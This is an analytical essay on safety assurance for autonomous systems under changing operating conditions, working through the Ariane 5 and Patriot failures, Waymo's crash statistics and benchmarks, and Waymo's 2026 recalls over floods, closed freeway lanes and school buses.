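1. Engineers write down each assumption about the environment, as a range of values where possible.
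2. They link it to the design decisions, tests and safety claims that depend on it.
3. When the environment changes, they identify the assumptions that may no longer hold.
4. They follow the links and decide what to do about each item. One method described in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) marks the parts of a safety case for reuse, rechecking or revision.

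*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a University of York guide by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), addresses the first step. It asks developers to state when, where and under what conditions an autonomous system will operate, in an "operational domain model", which extends the ODD to systems other than cars. They must then check that the model has the right scope and level of detail. For an office robot, the entry "door" is too coarse because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. By the same reasoning, the entry "Ariane 5 trajectory" would have been less useful than one giving the horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight.

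*Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025), from Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, covers the later steps. It considers a company that gradually enlarges an ODD, moves a system from Japan to Europe, or puts a warehouse vehicle on public roads. The institute links elements of the environment to safety requirements, and an algorithm then lists the requirements that need attention after a change. To compare environments, the institute groups their elements under shared concepts such as "Humans at Risk", which could cover both a warehouse worker and a pedestrian. Fraunhofer IESE sells services based on this work and gives no figures for how many affected requirements the algorithm finds or misses. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), a literature survey also largely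 from the institute, found a lack of methods for managing changes to an ODD.

A record for the Ariane units might have contained these three assumptions:

| Assumption | What depended on it | Status on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BH stays within 16 bits for the first 40 seconds of flight | Leaving the conversion unprotected | False, because horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast |
| A late halt in the countdown requires a quick realignment | Running the alignment software after lift-off | No longer applies, because the countdown is different |
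| An error means that the hardware has broken | Shutting down the unit and relying on the spare | False, as it had been on Ariane 4 |

Considering the new trajectory would have directed engineers to the assumption in the first row. They would have recalculated BH, found that it overflowed and revised the decision to leave it unprotected. Considering the new countdown would have directed them to the second row, and stopping the alignment software at lift-off would have prevented this failure even if nobody had recalculated BH. The third assumption is harder to find by looking at what changed, because it was just as wrong on Ariane 4.

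The project's preference for leaving working code alone was reasonable. At Dhahran, an incomplete improvement had stopped two errors from cancelling. But rechecking an assumption doesn't require changing the code, and the engineers could have recalculated BH without doing so. The greater burden is labour. Manual work dominates this kind of analysis in industry, according to a case study cited in *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (2026). Generous linking also lengthens the work, since people have to sort out the items that a change does not really affect.

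The method finds only assumptions that someone wrote down. The Ariane partners had agreed on the assumption about BH, but the source code did not refer to the reasoning behind it, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that this hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The Board recommended searching all the flight software for implicit assumptions about the values of quantities. Such a search can work well when the limit is in the code, as the engineers' list of seven variables shows. It is much less likely to find a belief about why errors happen. In a discussion on a University of Bielefeld site, Le Lann accepts that good software engineering might, with luck, have led someone to ask about the range of horizontal velocity. He thinks it much less likely that anyone would have asked what kinds of processor failure the design assumed.

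The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues covers only the work done before a system enters service, but the Patriot's running time changed while soldiers were using it. A crew that leaves a machine switched on may not realise it has changed anything, so nobody starts an analysis. Users can also be wrong about the environment from the start, as in the later case of AI agents whose test network was mistakenly thought to be isolated.

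### The four questions

The Ariane engineers listed BH among the variables that could overflow, but they left the trajectory that would determine its value out of the unit's requirements. The Army warned about the Patriot's running time but did not say how many hours were too many, so the warning was too vague for a crew to act on.

Nobody measured BH at Ariane 5's horizontal velocities before the launch. The Israeli data on the Patriot covered 8 hours of running, less than a twelfth of the time the Dhahran battery had been on.

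The failure mechanism could be understood far more completely for Ariane and the Patriot than for the O-rings. Anyone with the Ariane software and the planned trajectory could have calculated whether BH would fit. The Patriot's shift was proportional to running time, so extrapolating from 8 hours to 20 was much safer than extending the O-ring curve by 22 degrees.

The claim that BH had a large margin of safety was a kind of prediction, but the engineers did not check it against Ariane 5's trajectory, so the launch was its first test. For two weeks before the Patriot attack, the Army had the data to predict that the system would fail after about 20 hours of continuous operation, but it did not make the calculation.

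## Robotaxis: how crash rates vary by city and time of day

Ariane 5 was exposed to its new environment once, for less than a minute. A robotaxi fleet drives millions of miles a week in conditions that vary by street, hour and weather, so its record could contain the measurements that the rocket's engineers lacked. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest such record. Its average safety is very good, but the record is much less informative about how risk changes from one condition to another.

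### Two counts of the same fleet

Waymo publishes its crash statistics on its Safety Impact hub website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that operators of automated vehicles must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault and compares its crash rate with a benchmark, the rate for human-driven cars in the same counties, which it calculates from police reports and traffic counts. The comparison excludes freeways.

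Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, 95% below the human benchmark of 0.21. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury, against a benchmark of 3.77, and 0.29 crashes that set off an airbag, against 1.61, both 82% lower. The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Judging by Waymo's percentages, its cars had three serious-injury crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

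The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made an independent count from the same federal reports, for July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Operators had to report scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of every incident. They started with 977 incidents from all companies and removed those that weren't crashes, took place off public roads or happened during manual driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

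Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo alone. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction is smaller than those on the hub partly because this count includes minor crashes. Waymo also raises its human injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Teoh and colleagues made no such correction.

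### Why San Francisco looks different

The IIHS results differ sharply between cities. These are crashes per million miles, with the injury reductions worked out from the published rates:

| Area | Waymo, all | Human, all | Difference | Waymo, injury | Human, injury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
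| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |

Austin can be set aside because its figure comes from two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly four times the human rate. (The IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives Austin's figure as 4% instead of 3%.)

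San Francisco's 35% reduction is weak evidence that the cars cope worse with that city, because most of the gap comes from the lower crash rate of its human drivers. Their rate is about half that of human drivers in Phoenix. If it matched Phoenix's rate of 4.63, the reduction in San Francisco would be 66%. Waymo's rates in the two cities also differ, but they are based on 25 crashes in San Francisco and 31 in Phoenix, and a difference this large would arise about one time in five if the true rates were equal.

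The human rate is probably too low because the police files omit many crashes without injuries. In San Francisco, 53% of the human crashes in the table involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. This gap more likely reflects unrecorded crashes without injuries in San Francisco than a real difference in how often crashes hurt people. In release notes for the hub, Waymo (2025) says that California's police data systematically under-report crashes with only property damage, and it stopped displaying comparisons based on all police-reported crashes. Arizona also requires a report at $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000. When the comparison is limited to injury crashes, which California agencies must report, the figures for the three large cities fall between 76% and 81%.

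The choice of area also affects the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, as defined by the Census Bureau, while Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, used San Francisco county alone and found 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles. That is more than double the IIHS figure of 2.40, although the years and vehicle types also differ. So analysts can rank San Francisco as either the safest or the most dangerous of the four places for human drivers.

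### Reweighting the benchmark by place and hour

Even a county is coarse. Waymo's passengers want to go to busy districts, where human drivers crash more often, and a county average mixes these with quiet suburbs. Chen and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, corrected for this by dividing each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell $s$ they calculated the human crash rate $\lambda_s$, and then averaged the rates using the robotaxis' mileage $m_s$ as the weight:

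$$B=\frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

This is the exposure formula with human risks and robotaxi exposures. The result, $B$, is the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo's cars drive.

Using 21.9 million robotaxi miles up to June 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the correction raised the benchmark by 38% in San Francisco (from 5.86 to 8.08), 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where human crash rates are low, so the correction initially lowered the city's benchmark. It began to raise the benchmark as the service spread to the dense north-east of the city. An analyst who kept a single benchmark throughout would have mistaken the effect of this expansion for a change in how safely Waymo's cars drove.

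Adjusting for the hour requires traffic counts by time of day, which are scarce. Chen and colleagues had them only for San Francisco in 2016. Waymo drove 40% of its miles there between 6:30 pm and 3 am, while human drivers drove 24% of theirs. The human crash rate in those hours was 25% above average. The adjustment raised the human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment.

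Waymo's researchers later obtained hourly traffic data for four counties from Inrix, a traffic data company. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, July 2026) compared human crashes in 2023 with robotaxi crashes over 127 million miles. Between midnight and 4 am, human drivers crashed at 2 to 4.8 times their average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the severity of the crash. Adjusting for place, day and hour together raised the human benchmark by 41% to 71%. Against that benchmark, the robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

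The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, which matters a lot because human crash rates differ so much. But the formula uses only human crash risks, and its only data from the robotaxis is where and when they drive, so it can't show whether a robotaxi is more dangerous at 2 am than at noon. Human risk rises at night partly because people drive drunk or tired. Computers don't get drunk or tired, but robotaxis still share the road with people who do.

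Scanlon and colleagues also found that the fleet had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every time window. This comparison doesn't show how the fleet's own risk changes with the time of day. For example, if human risk rose from 1 in the daytime to 5 at night, while the robotaxi's rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the robotaxi would be safer at all hours, but its risk would still quadruple at night. A company planning a night service would want to know that.

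### How the robotaxi's own risk varies

The hub's figures allow a rough test across cities. Multiplying each area's injury-crash rate by its mileage gives the number of injury crashes there, for a total of 183. The table compares these counts with the counts expected if a robotaxi's risk per mile were the same everywhere, and with those expected if it varied between areas in proportion to the human benchmark.

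| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes | Expected if risk is the same everywhere | Expected if risk follows the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 62 | 32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 56 | 99 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 45 | 30 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The first assumption fits the data reasonably well. If the risk were identical in all five areas, a spread at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in five (chi-square of 6.2 with four degrees of freedom). The second assumption fits very poorly, with a chi-square of 59, which would occur by chance less than once in a billion trials if the assumption were true. The highest human injury-crash rate among the areas is 3.4 times the lowest, while the robotaxi's highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest. The robotaxi's rate is highest in Los Angeles, where the human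 benchmark is the second lowest.

So a city's human crash rate has been a poor predictor of how often robotaxis crash there. One weakness of this test is that Waymo pools data from all its software versions, and all the Atlanta miles are recent while some of the Phoenix miles date from 2020. Differences between cities could therefore hide differences between versions, or the reverse.

There is less evidence on how crash rates vary within a city. Teoh and colleagues report that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and that 3% of Waymo's crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers'. They warn against reading these shares as risks because they had no mileage by light or road surface. A fleet that does much of its driving at night will have many of its crashes then, even if driving at night is no riskier.

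Earlier research had the same problem. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers, matching them on the circumstances of the accident. Automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but they had 5.25 times as many accidents at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as many when turning. These two figures became well known, but the study included driver assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for driving, and a case-control study compares accidents without measuring the miles driven. If robotaxis did 10% of their driving at dusk and other cars did 2%, dusk would account for five times as large a share of robotaxi accidents even if it made neither kind of car more likely to crash. Abdel-Aty and Ding note in a supplement that accident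 frequency per distance travelled is crucial to their study.

A more recent study, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), avoids the need for mileage by comparing only the shares of different crash types. Jang used a language model to sort 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the crash types of a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes involving no other vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. This appears to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's finding about turning, but Jang points out that the two designs answer different questions and does not try to reconcile them.

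Jang also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal. The IIHS data show a similar pattern. Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% below the human rate, but its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance.

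These results partly explain how the environment affects a robotaxi's crash rate. The cars have eliminated most of the crashes that they could cause alone, and those that remain are largely due to other people's driving. If that is right, a robotaxi's risk in a new city should depend on how local drivers behave around it, such as how closely they follow. The overall human crash rate would be a weak substitute for measuring that behavior, since it also includes single-vehicle crashes, such as a driver hitting a tree.

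Injuries also depend on whether anybody is in the car. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap in injury severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This reply is convincing for the average, but a busier city with fuller cars could still have a higher injury rate with the same number of collisions.

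One company's crash record also cannot be applied to another company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco, excluding freeways, for Uber's drivers and the driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise. Waymo's rate was lower than that of Uber's drivers and Cruise's was higher, though the samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

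### A limit on the risk in a new mix

Somebody who knows only the fleet's overall risk can still put a limit on what happens when the mix of conditions changes. Let $p(e)$ be the old exposures, $p'(e)$ the new ones and $r(e)$ the conditional risks, which carry over unchanged. Suppose no condition becomes more than $k$ times as common, so that $p'(e)\le k\,p(e)$ for every $e$. Because no risk is negative,

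$$R'=\sum_e p'(e)\,r(e)\;\le\;k\sum_e p(e)\,r(e)=kR$$

The overall risk rises at most $k$-fold. In the earlier move to a rainier city, wet driving rose from 10% to 40% of all driving and dry driving fell, so $k=4$ and the limit is $4\times1.3=5.2$. The true value was 2.2. The limit is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every crash in the first city happened on wet roads. The wet risk would then have been 13, and the new total would be $0.4\times13=5.2$.

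Knowing the risk under each condition gives a tighter limit, which was 4 in the example. If Waymo's five areas are the conditions and their crash rates hold, its overall rate would stay between 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, the rate in Austin, and 0.86, the rate in Los Angeles, however it redistributed its driving among them. The rates for Austin and Atlanta are uncertain because they are based on small counts.

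The looser limit is useful for conditions that nobody has measured separately, such as the time of day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, human drivers do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 am, and Waymo's fleet does four times that share, or about 6%. If Waymo doubled its share to 12%, $k$ would be 2, and its injury-crash rate could rise from 0.67 to at most 1.34, still well below the human benchmark of 3.77. The limit would not exceed that benchmark until $k$ reached 5.6. A service that ran only in those four hours would have a $k$ of about 17 and a limit of about 11, which is too far above the benchmark to offer any reassurance.

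The calculation depends on defining conditions narrowly enough that the risk in each stays constant. In the example, splitting wet driving into drizzle and downpours, as before, shows that downpours rise from 2% of all driving to 20%, so $k$ is 10 and the limit is 13. Similarly, doubling the hours driven after midnight might triple the driving outside bars at closing time.

If the fleet has never driven in a condition, $p(e)=0$ and no finite $k$ satisfies the inequality. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles cannot be used to bound the risk of driving in Buffalo in January.

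### How many miles a new city requires

Atlanta is the newest of Waymo's five areas, with 8.6 million miles and no serious-injury crashes. Waymo lists this as a reduction of 100%. The human benchmark for Atlanta is 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about $0.22\times8.6=1.9$ over that distance. If crashes occur independently, a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15% chance ($e^{-1.9}$) of having none. The Atlanta data are therefore not enough to show that Waymo's cars have a lower serious-injury crash rate than human drivers there.

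To reach 95% confidence, the chance of a clean record at the human rate must fall to 5%. This happens when the expected number of crashes is 3, by the same rule of three that applied to driving in snow:

$$m=\frac{3}{0.22}\approx14\text{ million miles}$$

Waymo uses two-sided confidence intervals, a stricter standard that would require about 17 million miles. A single serious crash, even one caused by another driver, would raise the 14 million to about 22 million. Waymo's total in Atlanta grew from 5.4 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 8.6 million three months later. At that pace it would pass 14 million around the end of November.

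The required distance is longer where people drive more safely. A fleet would need 30 million clean miles in Phoenix, where the benchmark is 0.10, but fewer than 8 million in San Francisco, where it is 0.39. Fatal crashes are rarer still, and Waymo does not yet compare its record on them with that of human drivers. Its other July 2026 study covers fatal crashes involving human drivers in the 50 largest US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so the same proof would take 8.4 times as many miles in Boston as in Memphis.

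Injury crashes of any severity can provide evidence about robotaxi safety in a city before there are enough serious injuries to compare. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had 7 crashes with any injury, where the benchmark implies about 56, and chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. Concluding that serious injuries are also rarer requires assuming that a robotaxi's injury crashes are no more likely to be serious than a human driver's. Across all five areas, 3 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were serious, a smaller share than the roughly 1 in 18 for human drivers. The assumption is reasonable for Atlanta's surface streets but weaker for roads where the cars go faster.

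The record from other cities also helps in interpreting Atlanta's. If Atlanta's true rate were the fleet's overall rate of 0.011, the chance of a clean record over 8.6 million miles would be 91%, compared with 15% at the human rate. A clean record is about six times as likely at the fleet's rate as at the human rate. Someone who already expected the cars to perform in Atlanta as they do elsewhere should become more confident, and someone who suspected that Atlanta was different has a moderate reason to change their mind.

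### The four questions

Analysts have identified the factors that matter in ordinary city driving. Chen and colleagues adjusted for place and hour, and named weather, day of the week and season as factors to consider in later work. They also mention that the service stops when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, so the cars almost never drive in severe weather.

The published measurements are much better for human drivers than for robotaxis. Waymo publishes its own crash rates by city, but most of the work on time of day concerns the human benchmark. Waymo says a lack of data on human mileage limits finer comparisons. That is a good reason for having no human benchmark for wet roads at night, but Waymo could still calculate its own crash rate in those conditions, because its cars record where they drive and what the road is like. Other companies publish too little mileage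 data to calculate even an average crash rate, and federal rules do not require them to publish it.

Researchers only partly understand why crash rates vary by city and time of day. They have good explanations for why people crash more at night, and the types of crashes robotaxis have suggest that their remaining risk comes mostly from other drivers. Neither is enough to calculate a crash rate for a new city.

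Waymo writes that its safety process should bring similar results as it expands into new areas, but gives no number. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations. A simple forecast would have been that each new area has the same injury-crash rate as the others combined. In hindsight, this forecast is close for Atlanta, which had 7 injury crashes against 6 expected, and less accurate for Los Angeles, which had 58 against 41 expected. Both figures come from ordinary city driving on surface streets, and the forecast has no basis for freeways, where Waymo still had few miles, or for flooded roads.

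## Robotaxis on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's mileage provides almost no evidence about flooded roads or freeway construction zones, and in 2026 its cars failed in both. The company responded to each failure with a fix, which amounts to a prediction that the failure will stop. These events therefore show how well Waymo understood the conditions that caused the failures.

### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

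Waymo began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In April floodwater stranded one of its cars there, and on 20 April heavy rain swept a second car into Salado Creek. Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

On a road with a 40 mph limit, the second car detected a flood that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo reported the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall 3,791 vehicles. The report describes the defect as software that "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. It covers software dating back to March 2022, so the cars may have had this flaw for years in cities where fast roads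 seldom flood.

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. It called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to amend its report once it could describe the final remedy.

The new limits did not keep the cars out of floodwater. In May, one got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and by 22 May Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, the San Francisco news site SFist (2026) reported.

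Making the cars stop for any water would not solve the problem, because a car that stops too readily blocks the road and may be hit from behind. Engineers have to balance that against the risk that a car fails to stop and ends up in a creek. SFist points to a video of earlier Waymo software stopping in traffic for small puddles, and speculates that the engineers then overcorrected.

### Closed freeway lanes

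Waymo started freeway rides in late 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

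Waymo stopped its freeway rides again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned closures and let remote staff help a car that had entered one. According to the filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but press reports such as *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) date the return to late July.

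The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. Several officers had to block it with their cars, according to *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

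Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove through coned-off lanes three days later.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless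 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on a repair, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

### School buses and a power cut

The school-bus failure began with a change in the cars rather than in their surroundings. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on past the extended arm.

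According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September. In October engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these events and traced it to the new software. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, within eight weeks of the first case, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Police had issued 12 citations related to the fault, and there had been no collisions.

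BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed 19 violations and said at least five came after Waymo had reported the problem fixed. The correction took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, so cars still running the old software might explain some of those five, but they can't explain the later violations. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had failed.

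A Waymo that reached an intersection with dead traffic lights could send a request for a remote worker to confirm how to proceed. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, lights failed across much of the city, and so many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up. Stalled robotaxis added to the gridlock.

Suppose that 800 cars each ask staff for help once every four hours and that each answer takes 30 seconds. The staff receive 200 requests an hour, or 100 minutes of work, which two people can handle. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, they receive 9,600 requests an hour, or 4,800 minutes of work, which requires 80 people. Without enough staff, the fleet would get stuck even if every car had an excellent record at dead traffic lights. Those records come from days when few other cars needed help. Ariane 5's second inertial unit was similarly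 a poor backup because the conditions that disabled one unit also disabled the other.

### How the fixes fared

| Fix | What it should have prevented | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus software, November 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | More violations, and a federal inquiry a year later |
| Weather limits and map changes, 20 April 2026 | Driving into floods on fast roads | A car stranded in Atlanta in May, and service suspended in four cities |
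| Better awareness of freeway closures, after the April events | Entering planned construction zones | Seven cars in closed lanes on 18 May |
| Construction-zone software, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Narrower operating limits, 6 November | Meeting freeway closures | Three incidents on 9 November |
| No driverless freeway rides, from 11 November | Any incident in a closed freeway lane | No reported incident by the end of November |

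The June software may have prevented some failures, even though others continued. The spring events involved 13 cars in 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May, and the autumn events involved 11 in 40 days, from 1 October to 9 November. If the software had removed nine failures out of ten, one or two would have been likely in the autumn, unless the cars were passing about eight times as many closures as before. Waymo had more cars by then and had expanded its Californian service area in August, but the recalled fleet had grown by only 16%, from 3,871 to 4,488 vehicles. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the software helped, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed without entering.

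The spring failures also had at least two causes. In Phoenix the cars missed signs for planned closures. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, in some cases perhaps because they were avoiding something else. Better knowledge of planned closures addresses the first problem but does little for a car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid another hazard. "Freeway construction zone" was too coarse a category, as "wet road" was in the example of drizzle and downpours.

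The flood fix had a similar gap. Waymo's recall concerned faster roads, so a flooded side street fell outside the defect it described.

### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo continued to cite its overall safety record during these events, and that record was still good. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both the ban and the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and the two facts are compatible.

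Floods on fast roads are so rare that even a very high crash risk there would hardly change a fleet's average crash rate. Suppose that one mile in ten million is on a flooded fast road, or about 27 of the fleet's 271 million miles. If the fleet had an injury crash on every one of those miles, its rate would rise by 0.1, from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles. That is still 80% below the human benchmark of 3.77, so the fleet's published record would be excellent even though a passenger in San Antonio during a storm would be in great danger.

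The crash rate doesn't include the freeway events because driving past road workers without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash, and because the published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and it told reporters that the recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The absence of injuries supports the company only weakly. If each of the 11 autumn incidents carried the same independent chance of a collision, seeing no collisions would be compatible with a chance as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Incidents that share a closure or a night are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further. The San Antonio incident caused no injuries partly because the car was empty.

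A better argument for Waymo is that people also drive into floods and closed lanes and past school buses, and without their rates nobody can say that robotaxis do it more often. Waymo's safety board did look at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on that recall. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says the data show that automated vehicles are safer than people, although they often can't understand context.

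But a human benchmark would not settle whether freeway driving should continue. A human driver who misreads the cones makes one mistake, while every arriving car that runs the same software can repeat it. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in one day in May. Several stray cars in one night pose a different danger to a road crew than one a month, even if the yearly totals are the same.

### The limits of an ODD list

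An operational design domain (ODD) is only as good as the list of conditions it contains. The safety researchers Ryan and McDermid point out that this list reflects human judgement about what matters. People tend to include conditions that are easy to name and measure, such as heavy rain, but these may not be the conditions that endanger the car.

Waymo already stopped its service when rainfall passed certain thresholds. But rainfall only roughly predicts the depth of water on a given road, which also depends on drainage, terrain and rain that fell earlier or elsewhere. A threshold that works in one city can be wrong in another where water collects in low crossings. Adding "flooded road" to the list of excluded conditions makes the intention clearer, but it doesn't help a dispatcher predict whether a particular road will be under water in 20 minutes.

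Another reason freeway closures are difficult to list is that some changes to a road can't be mapped in advance. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps made beforehand, and Infobae notes that sudden changes can make the map differ from what the sensors find. The map can include a planned closure, but not a cone that the wind has moved or an officer's decision to hold back traffic.

Even a perfect list of permitted conditions helps only if the car can detect when it has left them and can then reach a safe state. In San Antonio the car detected water that might be too deep but had no adequate response, and a longer list would not have given it one.

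### Narrowing the ODD and repairing the car

In the exposure formula, a dangerous condition adds $p\,r$ to the overall risk. Narrowing the ODD reduces the exposure $p$, and repairing the car reduces the conditional risk $r$. If a restriction misses a fraction $m$ of the encounters and a repair leaves a fraction $f$ of the risk in each, the remaining contribution is

$$m\,f\,p\,r$$

A restriction that misses 10% of floods, combined with a repair that removes 80% of the risk, leaves $0.1\times0.2=2\%$ of the original danger. This assumes that the repair works equally well in the encounters the restriction misses. It may work less well in them, because a flash flood that no forecaster predicted could also be unusually deep or fast.

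A restriction can take effect much sooner than a repair. Waymo narrowed its operating limits on the day of the San Antonio accident, but took four weeks after the Bay Area incidents to begin installing the June repair. A restriction also requires much less understanding. Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, even if nobody knows why they do it.

How well a restriction works depends on how easily the car can recognise its boundary. A ban on all freeways can be drawn on a map, so $m$ is close to zero, but a ban on freeway closures requires somebody to know where the closures are. Incidents happened about once every five days before the restriction of 6 November, and three happened in the five days after it. That is too few incidents to conclude that the restriction was useless, but there is no sign that it worked.

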